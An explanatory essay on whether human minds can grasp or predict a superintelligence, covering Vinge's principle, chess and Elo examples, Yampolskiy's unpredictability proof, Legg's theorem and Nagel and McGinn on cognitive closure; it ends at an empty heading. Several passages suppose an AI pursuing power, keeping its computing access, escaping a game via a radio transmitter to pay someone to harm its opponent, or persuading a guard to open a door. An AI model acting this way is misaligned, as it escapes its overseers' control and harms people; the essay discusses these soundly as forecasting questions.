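# Can people grasp an intelligence greater than their own? The argument from human cognitive limits

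## What the argument claims, and the explanation it competes with

Superintelligence means a machine, or a group of machines, that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (CBS News, September 2026) quotes a petition to halt its development, in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute uses nearly these words. No such system exists, but the idea dates to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he pointed out, the machine could design better ones. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted Good's argument and added that people could not foresee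 what would happen after such a machine arrived.

Many people hear all this and carry on as before. The inability explanation is that they cannot do otherwise, because a human mind cannot picture what a greater one would do. The unwillingness explanation is that they could picture it but resist, because the conclusion is unwelcome or would require sacrifices. A third explanation is reasoned disagreement, in which some people have weighed the evidence and rejected the claim, which need not be a failure. It matters which explanation is right, because more explaining will not help someone who is unable to follow, and someone with a good counterargument deserves a response to it rather than a theory about why they disagree.

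### The argument in steps

People who offer the inability explanation seldom set it out in full. In its strongest form it runs roughly like this:

1. To grasp what an agent would do, a person has to represent the options open to that agent and its reasons for choosing among them.
2. A sufficiently capable agent has options and reasons that a less capable mind cannot represent, however many facts that mind has and however long it tries.
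3. A superintelligence would stand in that relation to every human being, in nearly every domain.
4. People give little weight to a possibility that they cannot represent.
5. Therefore people fail to take superintelligence seriously because their minds cannot represent what it would do, and not because they refuse to.

When people state this argument in terms of "perceiving" a higher intelligence, they mean noticing that an agent has some ability and holding a usable picture of that ability in mind.

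The weakest step is probably the claim that people give little weight to what they cannot represent. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning still signs the consent form, and may be very frightened. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which show at most that inability would be enough to produce neglect. Unwillingness could still contribute, so the words "and not because they refuse to" need separate support.

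A limit common to all human minds also cannot explain why some people take the prospect seriously and others are sceptical. Good, Vinge and the people who signed the petition took it seriously, although they would have the same limit as the sceptics. A shared limit could explain only a shortfall that everyone shares, such as a general tendency to guess too low. A defender can reply that some people are better than others at imagining greater minds, but that is a different and more modest claim, and someone would have to measure the difference in ability.

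Reasoned disagreement is easy to find. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought that comprehensive human-level skill was years if not decades away, and gave multitasking as an example of something people still do better. He said people should watch for AI that learns independently and acts on what it has learned. Either of them may be badly wrong about the timing. But West has an idea of what would change his assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he cannot imagine an intelligence greater than his own at all.

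### Five tasks inside the word "grasp"

So far "grasp" has had several meanings. Suppose a beginner watches a chess master play a club opponent. The beginner might try to do at least five things, and the chances of success are quite different for each.

| Task | What the observer has to do | The beginner at the board |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Say what the more capable agent will do | Cannot name most of the master's moves, but rightly expects the master to win |
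| Conceive | Arrive at the agent's ideas unaided | Would never have thought of giving up a rook for a lasting grip on the centre |
| Understand | Follow an idea or result once someone lays it out | Can follow the sacrifice when the master replays it slowly afterwards |
| Recognise | Tell that the agent is more capable | Knows from the results that the master is stronger, though not from the moves |
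| Forecast | Say when an agent of a given ability will appear | Can guess from rating lists when a gifted junior will overtake the master |

Although the case is only an illustration, it shows that failing at one task does not imply failing at the rest. It is almost a matter of logic that the beginner cannot name all the moves, since a beginner who could name them could also play them (writers on AI call this Vinge's principle). The beginner can make the guess about the junior without understanding any move.

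The premises are most plausible as claims about predicting what a greater intelligence will do and conceiving its thoughts. Taking superintelligence seriously seems to depend mostly on two other tasks, recognising that a system is stronger and forecasting roughly when a much stronger one might arrive. A person who can do both has reason to prepare without knowing what the stronger system will do. So even if people cannot imagine a superintelligence's thoughts, it does not follow that they cannot foresee its arrival.

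### Campbell's letter

The best-known early statement of inability comes from Vinge's own career. In 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His sister found the plot dull except for the part where the scientists first try the device on a chimpanzee. So he wrote the chimpanzee's story, "Bookworm, Run!", and put off what he called "the important story, the one with a human hero", as he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, bought "Bookworm, Run!".

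Vinge never wrote the important story. He once tried "something similar", and Campbell's rejection letter began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounts this in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, in a passage that the web page *Vinge's Law* reproduces. Because Campbell said that no one else could write the story either, he was, on the face of it, making a claim about human minds rather than faulting a young writer's skill or courage. Vinge took a practical lesson from the letter, "Keep your supermen offstage", or else write about them as children or in disguise. He also concluded more generally that extrapolation breaks down when a writer tries to apply it to intelligences greater than his own.

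The letter is weak evidence. It is one editor's opinion about fiction, recalled by the author he turned down. It concerns whether people can conceive of a superhuman character's thoughts, because a novelist has to supply them. It doesn't address whether a bystander could recognise such a character or when engineers might build one.

Vinge's wording varied, so it is not entirely clear how much he thought people would fail to understand. In the 1993 essay he wrote that science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future". He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that things would be "completely unknowable beyond that point". In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview for Lightspeed, he said that Mark Twain, if brought into the twenty-first century, would understand it in a day or two, whereas nobody could explain our world to a goldfish. He added that people who had amplified their own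 intelligence would not find the new world unintelligible. He made his mildest claim in September 1998, in an email-list debate with Hal Finney, Robin Hanson and colleagues (1998), where he said only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

That last version allows for a good deal of understanding, and Finney argued that even the insect analogy does. A butterfly knows nothing of human society, but it avoids large animals, including people. Some of those people would try to catch it, so its crude model of humans is correct as far as it goes. Lice and roaches do even better, thriving alongside us. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple aspects of a posthuman mind's behaviour without coming close to understanding its thoughts. The analogy is slightly too favourable to us, because natural selection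 has had a very long time to fit insects to large animals, while nobody has any experience with superintelligence. But it counts against the view that a large gap in ability leaves the weaker side with no understanding of the stronger.

In the essay where he describes the opaque wall, Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He evidently thought he could estimate when a superhuman mind would appear even though he could not conceive of one.

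### Unwelcome conclusions and missing facts

More than a decade before Campbell's letter, Alan Turing had attributed resistance to the idea of thinking machines to what people want to believe. One of the objections he answered in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which he called "Heads in the Sand", is that "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope and believe that they cannot think. Turing remarked that people seldom say this so openly, but that the feeling "affects most of us who think about it at all". He wrote that people like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then they could not lose their commanding position. He expected the feeling to be quite strong in intellectual people, since they value the power of thinking more than others do and are more inclined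 to base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the argument substantial enough to refute, and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps from the idea of the transmigration of souls.

This is a clear statement of the unwillingness explanation, although Turing gave no evidence for it beyond his own observation, and he was discussing machines that think, not machines that think better than everyone. The fear he described, of losing a commanding position, applies to those machines as well. But a person who has this fear may also have a sound argument against the conclusion they dread.

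A few pages later, Turing offered another cause, which fits neither explanation. People say that a machine will never be kind, learn from experience, or do something really new, usually without giving any support. Turing thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The mistake comes from a poor sample rather than a defect of mind or will, and wider experience would correct it.

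In *Profiles of the Future*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) sorted failed prophecies into failures of nerve and failures of imagination, a distinction that superficially resembles the one between unwillingness and inability. The astronomer Simon Newcomb showed a failure of nerve when he "proved" that flight was impossible although, according to Clarke, all the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke called such failures "not so much intellectual as moral". His example of a failure of imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies and was later proved wrong by the spectroscope. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope. He defined a failure of imagination as one in which a forecaster has organized the available facts correctly, but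 the vital ones are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not admit that they might exist.

Failure of nerve corresponds fairly well to unwillingness, but failure of imagination does not correspond to inability, because Comte lacked a discovery, not the capacity to understand it. Clarke argued that Archimedes and Leonardo would soon feel at home with a helicopter, but that no one born before the twentieth century would have had the mental framework for a transistor or a nuclear reactor. He was therefore more pessimistic than Vinge about how well Twain would understand the present. Yet physicists with the same kind of brain acquired the framework for these devices within a few decades.

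Clarke also used the phrase more loosely. In a talk from about 1970 on life in the year 2001, he applied it to the chief engineer of the British post office, who supposedly said that the Americans needed the telephone but that Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer had the facts he needed, since the telephone already existed, but he had not worked out what would follow from it.

One weakness of all these diagnoses is that Clarke made them after he knew who had been wrong. Newcomb may have lacked courage, or he may have made an honest mistake in a hard calculation. Lord Rutherford, who worked out the structure of the atom, mocked the idea of harnessing its energy, and Clarke counted this as a failure of imagination because no one had yet discovered fission. It might equally count as reasoned disagreement that turned out wrong, since no reaction known to Rutherford released more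 energy than it took to start. An error alone is not enough to identify its cause. We also need evidence about how the person responds when the facts, the explanation or the stakes change.

### Whether "higher" means anything

The dispute presupposes that one intelligence can be higher than another, and critics object that intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. A modest definition is enough here. An agent has higher intelligence than a person in some domain if it reliably achieves goals there better than that person does. The comparison is always relative to a domain and a person, so a chess program has higher intelligence than nearly everyone in chess, but not in cooking. The definition concerns outcomes and leaves open whether the agent is conscious or thinks at all like a human.

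In its plain form, the objection is that minds have many abilities and no single number sums them up. This is correct. Let *aᵢ* be a machine's ability in domain *i* and *bᵢ* a person's, and let each one's overall score be the sum of its abilities, multiplied by positive weights *wᵢ*. If the machine is ahead in some domains and the person in others, the choice of weights can give either of them the higher score, and there is no fact about who is cleverer overall. But if *aᵢ* is greater than *bᵢ* in every domain, the difference in scores, the sum of *wᵢ*(*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*), is positive whatever the weights. The objection therefore refutes a universal ranking of minds, but not the possibility that one agent outperforms another in a great many domains at once, which is all the definition of superintelligence requires. "Essentially all" tasks does allow exceptions, so a critic could still deny that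 the machine is ahead overall by giving the exceptions enormous weight, but the machine would still be ahead in everything else.

In February 2026, The Conversation published another form of the objection, an opinion article arguing that comparing AI with human intelligence is a "category error". On this account, human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. No scientist works alone, groups can outperform their most capable members, and a benchmark that compares a machine with one person misses most of what humanity can do. The article is partly right, because outperforming every individual chemist is easier than outperforming chemistry as a whole. Good's definition mentions only "any man", so it requires only the easier of the two. The physicist Max Tegmark used the higher standard when he told CBS News that AIs which together are smarter than all eight billion people would certainly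 count. Taking collective intelligence into account raises the standard of comparison, but it does not show that nothing could meet it. The article also assumes that AI systems work in isolation and do not cooperate, but by September CBS News was describing AI agents that operate autonomously and collaboratively.

Collective intelligence also gives some reason to doubt the inability explanation. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan observed that reportedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and argued that firms and markets are already superhuman minds of a sort. If he is right, people have long lived among agents that outperform them, and they recognise this and plan around it. Vinge, however, thought the coming change would be of a different order, closer to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

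His reason involves a distinction that the outcome-based definition leaves out. In the 1993 essay, Vinge called a mind that is merely faster than a human one "weakly superhuman" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. Both kinds of superhuman mind would count as higher intelligence under the outcome-based definition, since both would win against humans. But a person could in principle follow the work of a merely faster mind by taking longer over it, so the premise that some thoughts are beyond any human's ability to represent requires the strong kind. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say precisely what that kind of mind would be like.

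## Predicting what a more intelligent agent will do

The beginner at the chessboard could not predict the master's moves but rightly expected the master to win. Both facts have a fairly exact explanation, which people usually illustrate with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### Vinge's principle

A club player cannot predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position. If she could, she could play those moves in her own tournament games and would play at least as well as Deep Blue, but Deep Blue plays much better than she does.

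Vinge's principle, in its general form, is that nobody can predict exactly what an agent will do in a domain where it is better than they are. This applies to the agent's makers too. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI reference work Arbital, someone who writes a superhuman chess program necessarily gives up the ability to predict its exact moves without machine aid.

One experiment comes close to putting the argument into practice, because a neural network trained to predict a very strong chess player's judgments became a strong player itself. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes how the network was trained to predict the value that Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, would give each legal move in a position. Using these predictions to choose its moves, without looking ahead, the network reached grandmaster level against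 humans.

Arbital restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Most adults can avoid losing at tic-tac-toe, for example, and greater intelligence can't improve on that. A reader of the entry objected that a person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is true in principle, though it would take unfeasibly long. But that person would also play as well as Deep Blue, if very slowly, so the derivation still holds. The principle limits what people can predict in the time they have and without a machine to do it for them.

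A person who cannot predict an agent should not conclude that the agent is smarter. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often chess programs choose the move that a human player made. No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than 46% of moves at any level of human skill. Maia, a network trained on human games, matched more than 52%. Looking ahead, which makes a program play better, made Maia worse at predicting people. Predicting someone's exact move requires a model of their habits and mistakes, which being better at chess does not supply.

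### RandomBlue

Although the club player cannot name Deep Blue's next move, she can put probabilities on it. Suppose another opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that Deep Blue will move a certain knight, RandomBlue moves that knight 10% of the time. Her forecast on every turn is the same for both opponents, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought very unlikely, she worries that she has missed something, whereas she assumes that such a move from RandomBlue is a blunder.

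A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose each position offers 20 legal moves, only one of which avoids defeat, and she has no idea which. She gives every move a probability of 1/20, whether Deep Blue or RandomBlue is playing. But she believes that Deep Blue will find the good move, whereas RandomBlue will choose it one time in 20. After three such turns, Deep Blue is still in the game, and RandomBlue has survived with a probability of (1/20)³, or one in 8,000.

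The club player has all the facts about the position. The rules determine which move is good, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power would work it out. It would then be certain that Deep Blue would play that move, so its forecasts for the two opponents would differ from the start. If its forecasts agreed in every position, it could multiply them along every possible game and would get the same chance of winning against both. The club player cannot do that multiplication, so she can hold the same beliefs about both opponents' moves and different beliefs about the result.

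Standard Bayesian theory describes a reasoner that knows all the logical consequences of its knowledge. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that such a reasoner cannot know that an agent will act rationally without also knowing what the agent will do. The theory therefore has trouble representing the club player, who is unsure of a smarter agent's next action but fairly sure of the outcome it will reach. Writers on AI call this state Vingean uncertainty.

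### How much the observer knows

We can measure both kinds of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If 20 moves are equally likely, the observer's uncertainty about the next move is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

For the result we can use Elo ratings, which chess organisations calculate from players' past results. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

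*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a gap of 800 points this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. If we ignore draws, *E* is the probability of a win, and the uncertainty about the result is −*E* log₂ *E* − (1 − *E*) log₂(1 − *E*), or about 0.08 bits. The observer is therefore more than fifty times as uncertain about the next move as about who will win. This depends heavily on the gap:

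| Elo gap | Stronger player's expected score | Uncertainty about the result, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings from a list of chess programs as of 19 April 2026, with Stockfish at 3652 and Leela at 3444. That gap of 208 points would leave nearly 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the result of a game between them. So we can be confident about which agent will come out ahead only if the gap is large or they play a long series of games.

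The figure of 4.3 bits probably overstates the observer's uncertainty. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, reports that Stockfish chooses the same move as players rated 1100 roughly 35% of the time. A player at that level who predicts that Stockfish will choose her own preferred move should therefore be right about as often. If she assigns that move a probability of 35% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19 moves, her uncertainty is about 3.7 bits.

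Two players can also agree on many moves and still differ greatly in strength. In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), a set of comparison networks chose the same move as Stockfish 21% to 40% of the time, depending on the network. Those that matched it more often generally played better, as one would expect from Vinge's principle. But the network that matched it most often was still rated more than 1,100 points below Stockfish.

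A person can know a result better than the steps towards it. The owner of a thermostat can say how warm the room will be tonight without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and on whether anyone leaves the door open. Because the thermostat adjusts to these changes, the owner only needs to know what temperature it is set to and that the heating is powerful enough to reach it.

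The first step of the inability argument is that a person has to represent an agent's options and reasons to grasp what it would do. The club player's case counts against this, because she predicts the result very well while representing hardly any of Deep Blue's reasons.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the unpredictability of superintelligence as a formal impossibility result. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Then that person can make the same decisions, and is therefore as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false. Yampolskiy also makes the separate claim that advanced AI would be incomprehensible.

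The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision. Someone who correctly predicts nine decisions in ten may still do far worse than the smarter agent, because a mistake on the tenth can lose the game. The proof therefore does not rule out partial prediction. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that unpredictability does not make "better-than-random statistical analysis" impossible. The subtitle of *Unpredictability of AI*, as published in a journal in 2020, also limits the claim to the impossibility of "Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent".

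The step from making the same decisions to being as smart is less secure. A child who has mastered tic-tac-toe knows which moves a superintelligence will avoid in that game, and that the game will end in a draw. The child may not know which of several equally good moves it will pick, but the choice doesn't affect the result. This doesn't make the child as smart as the superintelligence. The proof therefore depends on an unstated assumption that the domain is one in which people fall well short of perfect play. It also requires predictors to work unaided, because if a machine truthfully announced its plans, anyone could predict its actions by listening.

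With these conditions added, the argument seems sound. It shows that people cannot predict exactly and consistently, by their own efforts, what a superintelligence will do in domains they have not mastered. Yampolskiy also concludes that completely safe AI will never be possible, which assumes that safety requires predicting every action. That assumption is doubtful as a general rule, because a cut-out switch can keep a heater below a dangerous temperature even if nobody can predict when the thermostat will turn it on.

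His point about the limits of the chess example is stronger. In chess the rules fix the goal, there are only three results, and the loser doesn't care which moves led to the defeat. Outside chess, people may know a system's goal only in vague terms, such as making the world better, and many routes to a desirable state have harmful side effects. Someone who asks a superintelligence to cure a disease may be right to expect a cure and still have no idea what else will happen. Because that person also cares about how the system achieves the cure, being sure of the outcome is much less reassuring.

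### Strategies the observer has not thought of

Yampolskiy treats unpredictability and cognitive uncontainability as the same thing, but the distinction is useful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defined an agent as cognitively uncontainable in a domain when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Greater intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, allows for others. A program might search among possibilities that people find hard to think about, and surprise them while being less competent than they are. He thought most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things could be read this way.

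Uncontainability also depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

In the weak form of unpredictability, the agent does things that the observer did not think of. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that the observer does not know, so the observer would not recognise the strategy as a good one even after seeing it. The standard example is a medieval householder who wants to cool a room. He might think of bringing in water from a stream, or would at least see the point if someone suggested it. But *Strong uncontainability* explains that even with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, he would have no reason to expect the device to work until he learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

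The householder had the same kind of brain as we do but lacked some physics, much as Comte lacked the spectroscope. Strong uncontainability can therefore exist even when people are able to understand the ideas involved, and it doesn't settle whether people could understand every useful idea given a patient explanation.

It is unclear how far a superintelligence would be strongly uncontainable. One argument that it would be is that people in the tenth century could not anticipate the methods of the twentieth, and it would be surprising if we were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Another is that some domains, particularly human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and the exploits people have already found there were often surprising. However, *Strong uncontainability* points out that we know some domains well enough to be confident that no agent, however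 smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The apparent absence of alien visitors is also weak evidence that there is no undiscovered way to travel faster than light. These arguments are compatible, since a superintelligence could be bound by the chemistry we know and still find new ways to persuade people.

Even a simple game offers less protection against a smarter opponent than it seems to. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its circuits into a radio transmitter, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The scenario is far-fetched, but it shows that the Elo calculation assumed only results within the rules were possible.

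### Legg's theorem

A more mathematical limit on prediction comes from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, considered programs that try to predict an endless sequence of 0s and 1s produced by some other program. The complexity of a sequence, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that does its job. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every digit right. The theorem is that a predictor *p* which can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself satisfy

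*K*(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *n*. So a predictor that can handle all sequences up to a high level of complexity must be about that complex itself.

To prove this, we can build a sequence for any given predictor by making each digit the opposite of the one it predicts from the digits so far. The predictor is then wrong every time. The program that generates the sequence contains little more than a copy of the predictor and an instruction to do the opposite, so every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself. The same problem arises if the predictor gives probabilities, because the program can always choose the digit to which the predictor gives a lower probability.

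The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prove Vinge's principle, although it resembles such a proof. Some very complex sequences are trivial to predict. Legg gives the example of a long, patternless string followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always outputs "0" is right about every digit after the string ends. The theorem also ranks programs by length, and a long program isn't necessarily intelligent.

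The hard-to-predict sequences are also extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg shows that one simple predictor can learn every sequence whose generator produces its *n*th digit within 2ⁿ steps, at least for large *n*. The predictor tries more and more programs, runs them for longer and longer, and adopts one that fits the digits so far. Any real machine that acts at a steady rate is well within that bound. So if people had unlimited time and memory, the theorem would give no reason to think they would fail to predict a superintelligence. They fall short mainly because they have little time and memory, limits that Legg deliberately left out of the theorem.

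Legg notes that similar results hold when complexity includes computing time, and this version is closer to the human situation. An agent with enough computing power to simulate an observer, and a little to spare, can always do what the observer least expects. But a chess program that always avoided the expected move would have to decline obvious recaptures, and would soon lose. An agent with a goal can surprise people only where doing so doesn't interfere too much with that goal.

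### What remains predictable

Even when an observer doesn't know what an agent wants, some of its subgoals may be foreseeable. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* summarises Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent with a goal is likely to pursue power, because power makes most goals easier to reach. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. An observer can also infer subgoals from what an agent has made. Someone who found an alien machine with well-made pipes and superconducting cables could infer that its builders wanted to move fluid and electricity efficiently, without knowing what for. Yampolskiy thinks that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same subgoals, but the argument doesn't support a claim that strong, since an agent with a modest goal may already have all the power it needs. A tendency to pursue power would still give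 an observer a useful basis for prediction.

Other predictions come from limits that apply to every agent. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) points out that no system can do better than update its beliefs perfectly on the evidence it has. If that evidence doesn't settle a question, greater intelligence won't settle it either, although a smarter agent may know where to look for more evidence.

Chaos sets a limit with more practical consequences. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an initial error *δ* becomes *δe*^(*λt*) after time *t*, where *λ* is the rate of growth. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *Δ*, it lasts for a time

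*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Because of the logarithm, each million-fold improvement in measurement adds the same amount to *T*. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by 5¹², or about 240 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk. Measuring a million times more finely lets us predict only eight or nine more bounces. For the equation *xₜ* = *xₜ₋₁*² − 1.9, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) found that a million-fold improvement extended the forecast from 49 seconds to 74.

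Chaos would limit a superintelligence's predictions too. But Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, note that the statistics of simpler chaotic systems remain predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than we are at finding such patterns.

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* goes further and concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow, because a small advantage in single choices can become a large one in results. The paper itself estimates that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. Chaos also limits what an agent can achieve much less than what it can foresee, since agents can get what they want without predicting everything. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Superintelligence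 is not omniscience* pointed out that people cope with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that expert pinball players keep the ball where they can control it.

Claims about where a limit lies also need care. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that caps local weather forecasts at 15 or 16 days for any intelligent being. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the traditional two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 in GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and obtained forecasts that kept some skill beyond 30 days. They searched for the best starting conditions in hindsight, and nobody yet knows whether forecasters could find them in real time. Researchers also dispute whether such models reproduce the rapid growth of small errors at all, a question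 that *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) takes up. The two-week limit may well survive, but it is an estimate about a particular system and is less certain than the mathematics of chaos.

Some limits on prediction remain even with perfect measurement. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an idealised pinball machine, designed by the physicist Cristopher Moore, in which the ball's path carries out a computation and the ball leaves the machine when the computation ends. Predicting in every case whether the ball will ever come out would require solving the halting problem, which Turing proved no general procedure can do.

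Finally, having many agents makes outcomes harder to predict, for both people and superintelligences. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that large deployments of capable AI create situations with no precedent to learn from, and that agents who expect someone to predict them may change what they do. The chess example has one superior agent and one fixed goal. If several superhuman agents want different things, we cannot tell which will prevail just from knowing that each is very capable.

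### Sorting questions about a smarter agent

The research group AI Impacts compares tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, with chess, where machines do much better than people, and with pinball, where nobody can plan more than a few bounces ahead. This gives a reasonable way to start sorting questions:

1. Write the question so that someone could later mark the answer right or wrong, and say which domain it belongs to.
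2. If people already know the best play, answer directly, but check that the agent cannot act outside the domain.
3. If no agent could know the answer, ask about averages or ranges instead.
4. If the question asks for the exact actions of an agent that is better in the domain, treat it as unanswerable and give probabilities.
5. If it asks for a result, answer with confidence only if you know the agent's goal, have evidence of a large gap in ability, and can list the possible results.
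6. If you do not know the goal, ask about subgoals that would serve most goals, and state the answer as a tendency.
7. If it asks whether the agent could do some particular thing, say "no" only if that would break a well-tested law. That nobody can think of a way is not enough.

| Question | Answer the procedure gives |
|---|---|
| Which move will Stockfish play next against a club player? | Probabilities only |
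| Will Stockfish win the game? | Almost certainly |
| Where will a pinball be after 20 bounces? | No agent can say |
| What will a superintelligence with unknown goals do first? | Unanswerable |
| Will it try to keep its access to computing power? | Probably, as a tendency |
| Could it turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals? | No |
| Could it talk a guard into opening a door? | Nobody can rule it out |

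Anyone with a chess program can check the fourth and fifth steps by watching it play ten games against a much weaker player. Before each game, the observer writes down who they think will win, and before each of the program's moves, the move they expect. An observer in a state of Vingean uncertainty should get nearly all of the results right but most of the moves wrong.

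## Whether some ideas are beyond human minds

The medieval householder could not have foreseen an air conditioner, but a patient teacher could have explained one to him. The inability argument requires ideas that humans could never understand, however much teaching or time they had. Philosophers were arguing about whether such ideas exist long before anyone built a computer. Because nobody can produce an example, many of their arguments start from the limits of other animals.

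### What it is like to be a bat

Most bats perceive the world by sonar, giving high-pitched shrieks and listening for the echoes. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) asked what this is like for the bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms, seeing poorly and hanging upside down in an attic, but that only tells them what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does. Adding to human experience or taking parts of it away doesn't help, because the imagination has only human experience to work with. Nagel thought we can form a schematic idea of the bat's experiences, for instance that bats feel some version of pain and hunger, but can't conceive of their specific character.

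Nagel concluded that there may be facts that people could never represent, even if the species lasted forever, because the structure of our minds does not allow the concepts required. He distinguished these from facts that people merely fail to reach. The transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite sets, would have existed even if the Black Death had killed everyone before Georg Cantor discovered them, but they were always within human reach. For readers who doubted that inaccessible facts could exist, Nagel suggested imagining Martians who try and fail to conceive of human experience, and who would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to conceive.

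Nagel qualified this in a footnote. Some blind people detect nearby objects by clicking their tongues or tapping a cane, and someone who knew what that was like might be able to roughly imagine what a bat's sonar is like. So the barrier may be a matter of degree.

This barrier also applies to little besides experience. Nagel saw no comparable obstacle to human scientists learning how a bat's brain works, and he thought a Martian without eyesight could understand lightning as a physical event. If the same is true of a superintelligence, people might be able to understand its plans without ever knowing what it is like to be one, if it is like anything. The bat example also counts against the premise that people give little weight to what they cannot represent, since nearly everyone believes that bats have experiences.

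### Problems and mysteries

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) extended the idea from experience to scientific theories. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and humans may be able to grasp properties that a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. Minds, like bodies, are biological products, and McGinn saw no reason to expect the human mind to be able to grasp everything.

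He credited this picture to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky had distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them, and had suggested that the causes of human behaviour might be among the mysteries.

McGinn also described how closure might seem to a mind that has it. David Hume held that every idea is a copy of some impression. McGinn thought this was false of people, but we can imagine a mind of which it is true. Such a mind could think only about things it had perceived, so it could never form the concept of an atom. It might watch ice melt and sense that something needed explaining, but it could never find the explanation. McGinn believed that people are in this position with consciousness. He argued that some natural property of the brain must account for it, but that we cannot discover that property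 through introspection or any other means.

McGinn's evidence for cognitive closure is weaker than his definition of it. He pointed to the long failure to solve the mind-body problem, which he admitted was "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and to the depth of our bafflement. In later work he also argued from the idea that the mind consists of specialised modules, which Pérez finds inconclusive. People have claimed such limits before. In the seventeenth century, John Locke concluded that the true science of matter was forever beyond us, and McGinn himself conceded that Locke now appears to have been wrong. Anyone who claims that a problem is permanently beyond human minds is making a prediction about all future science, which is hard to do while the relevant science is missing.

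### The cost of a brain

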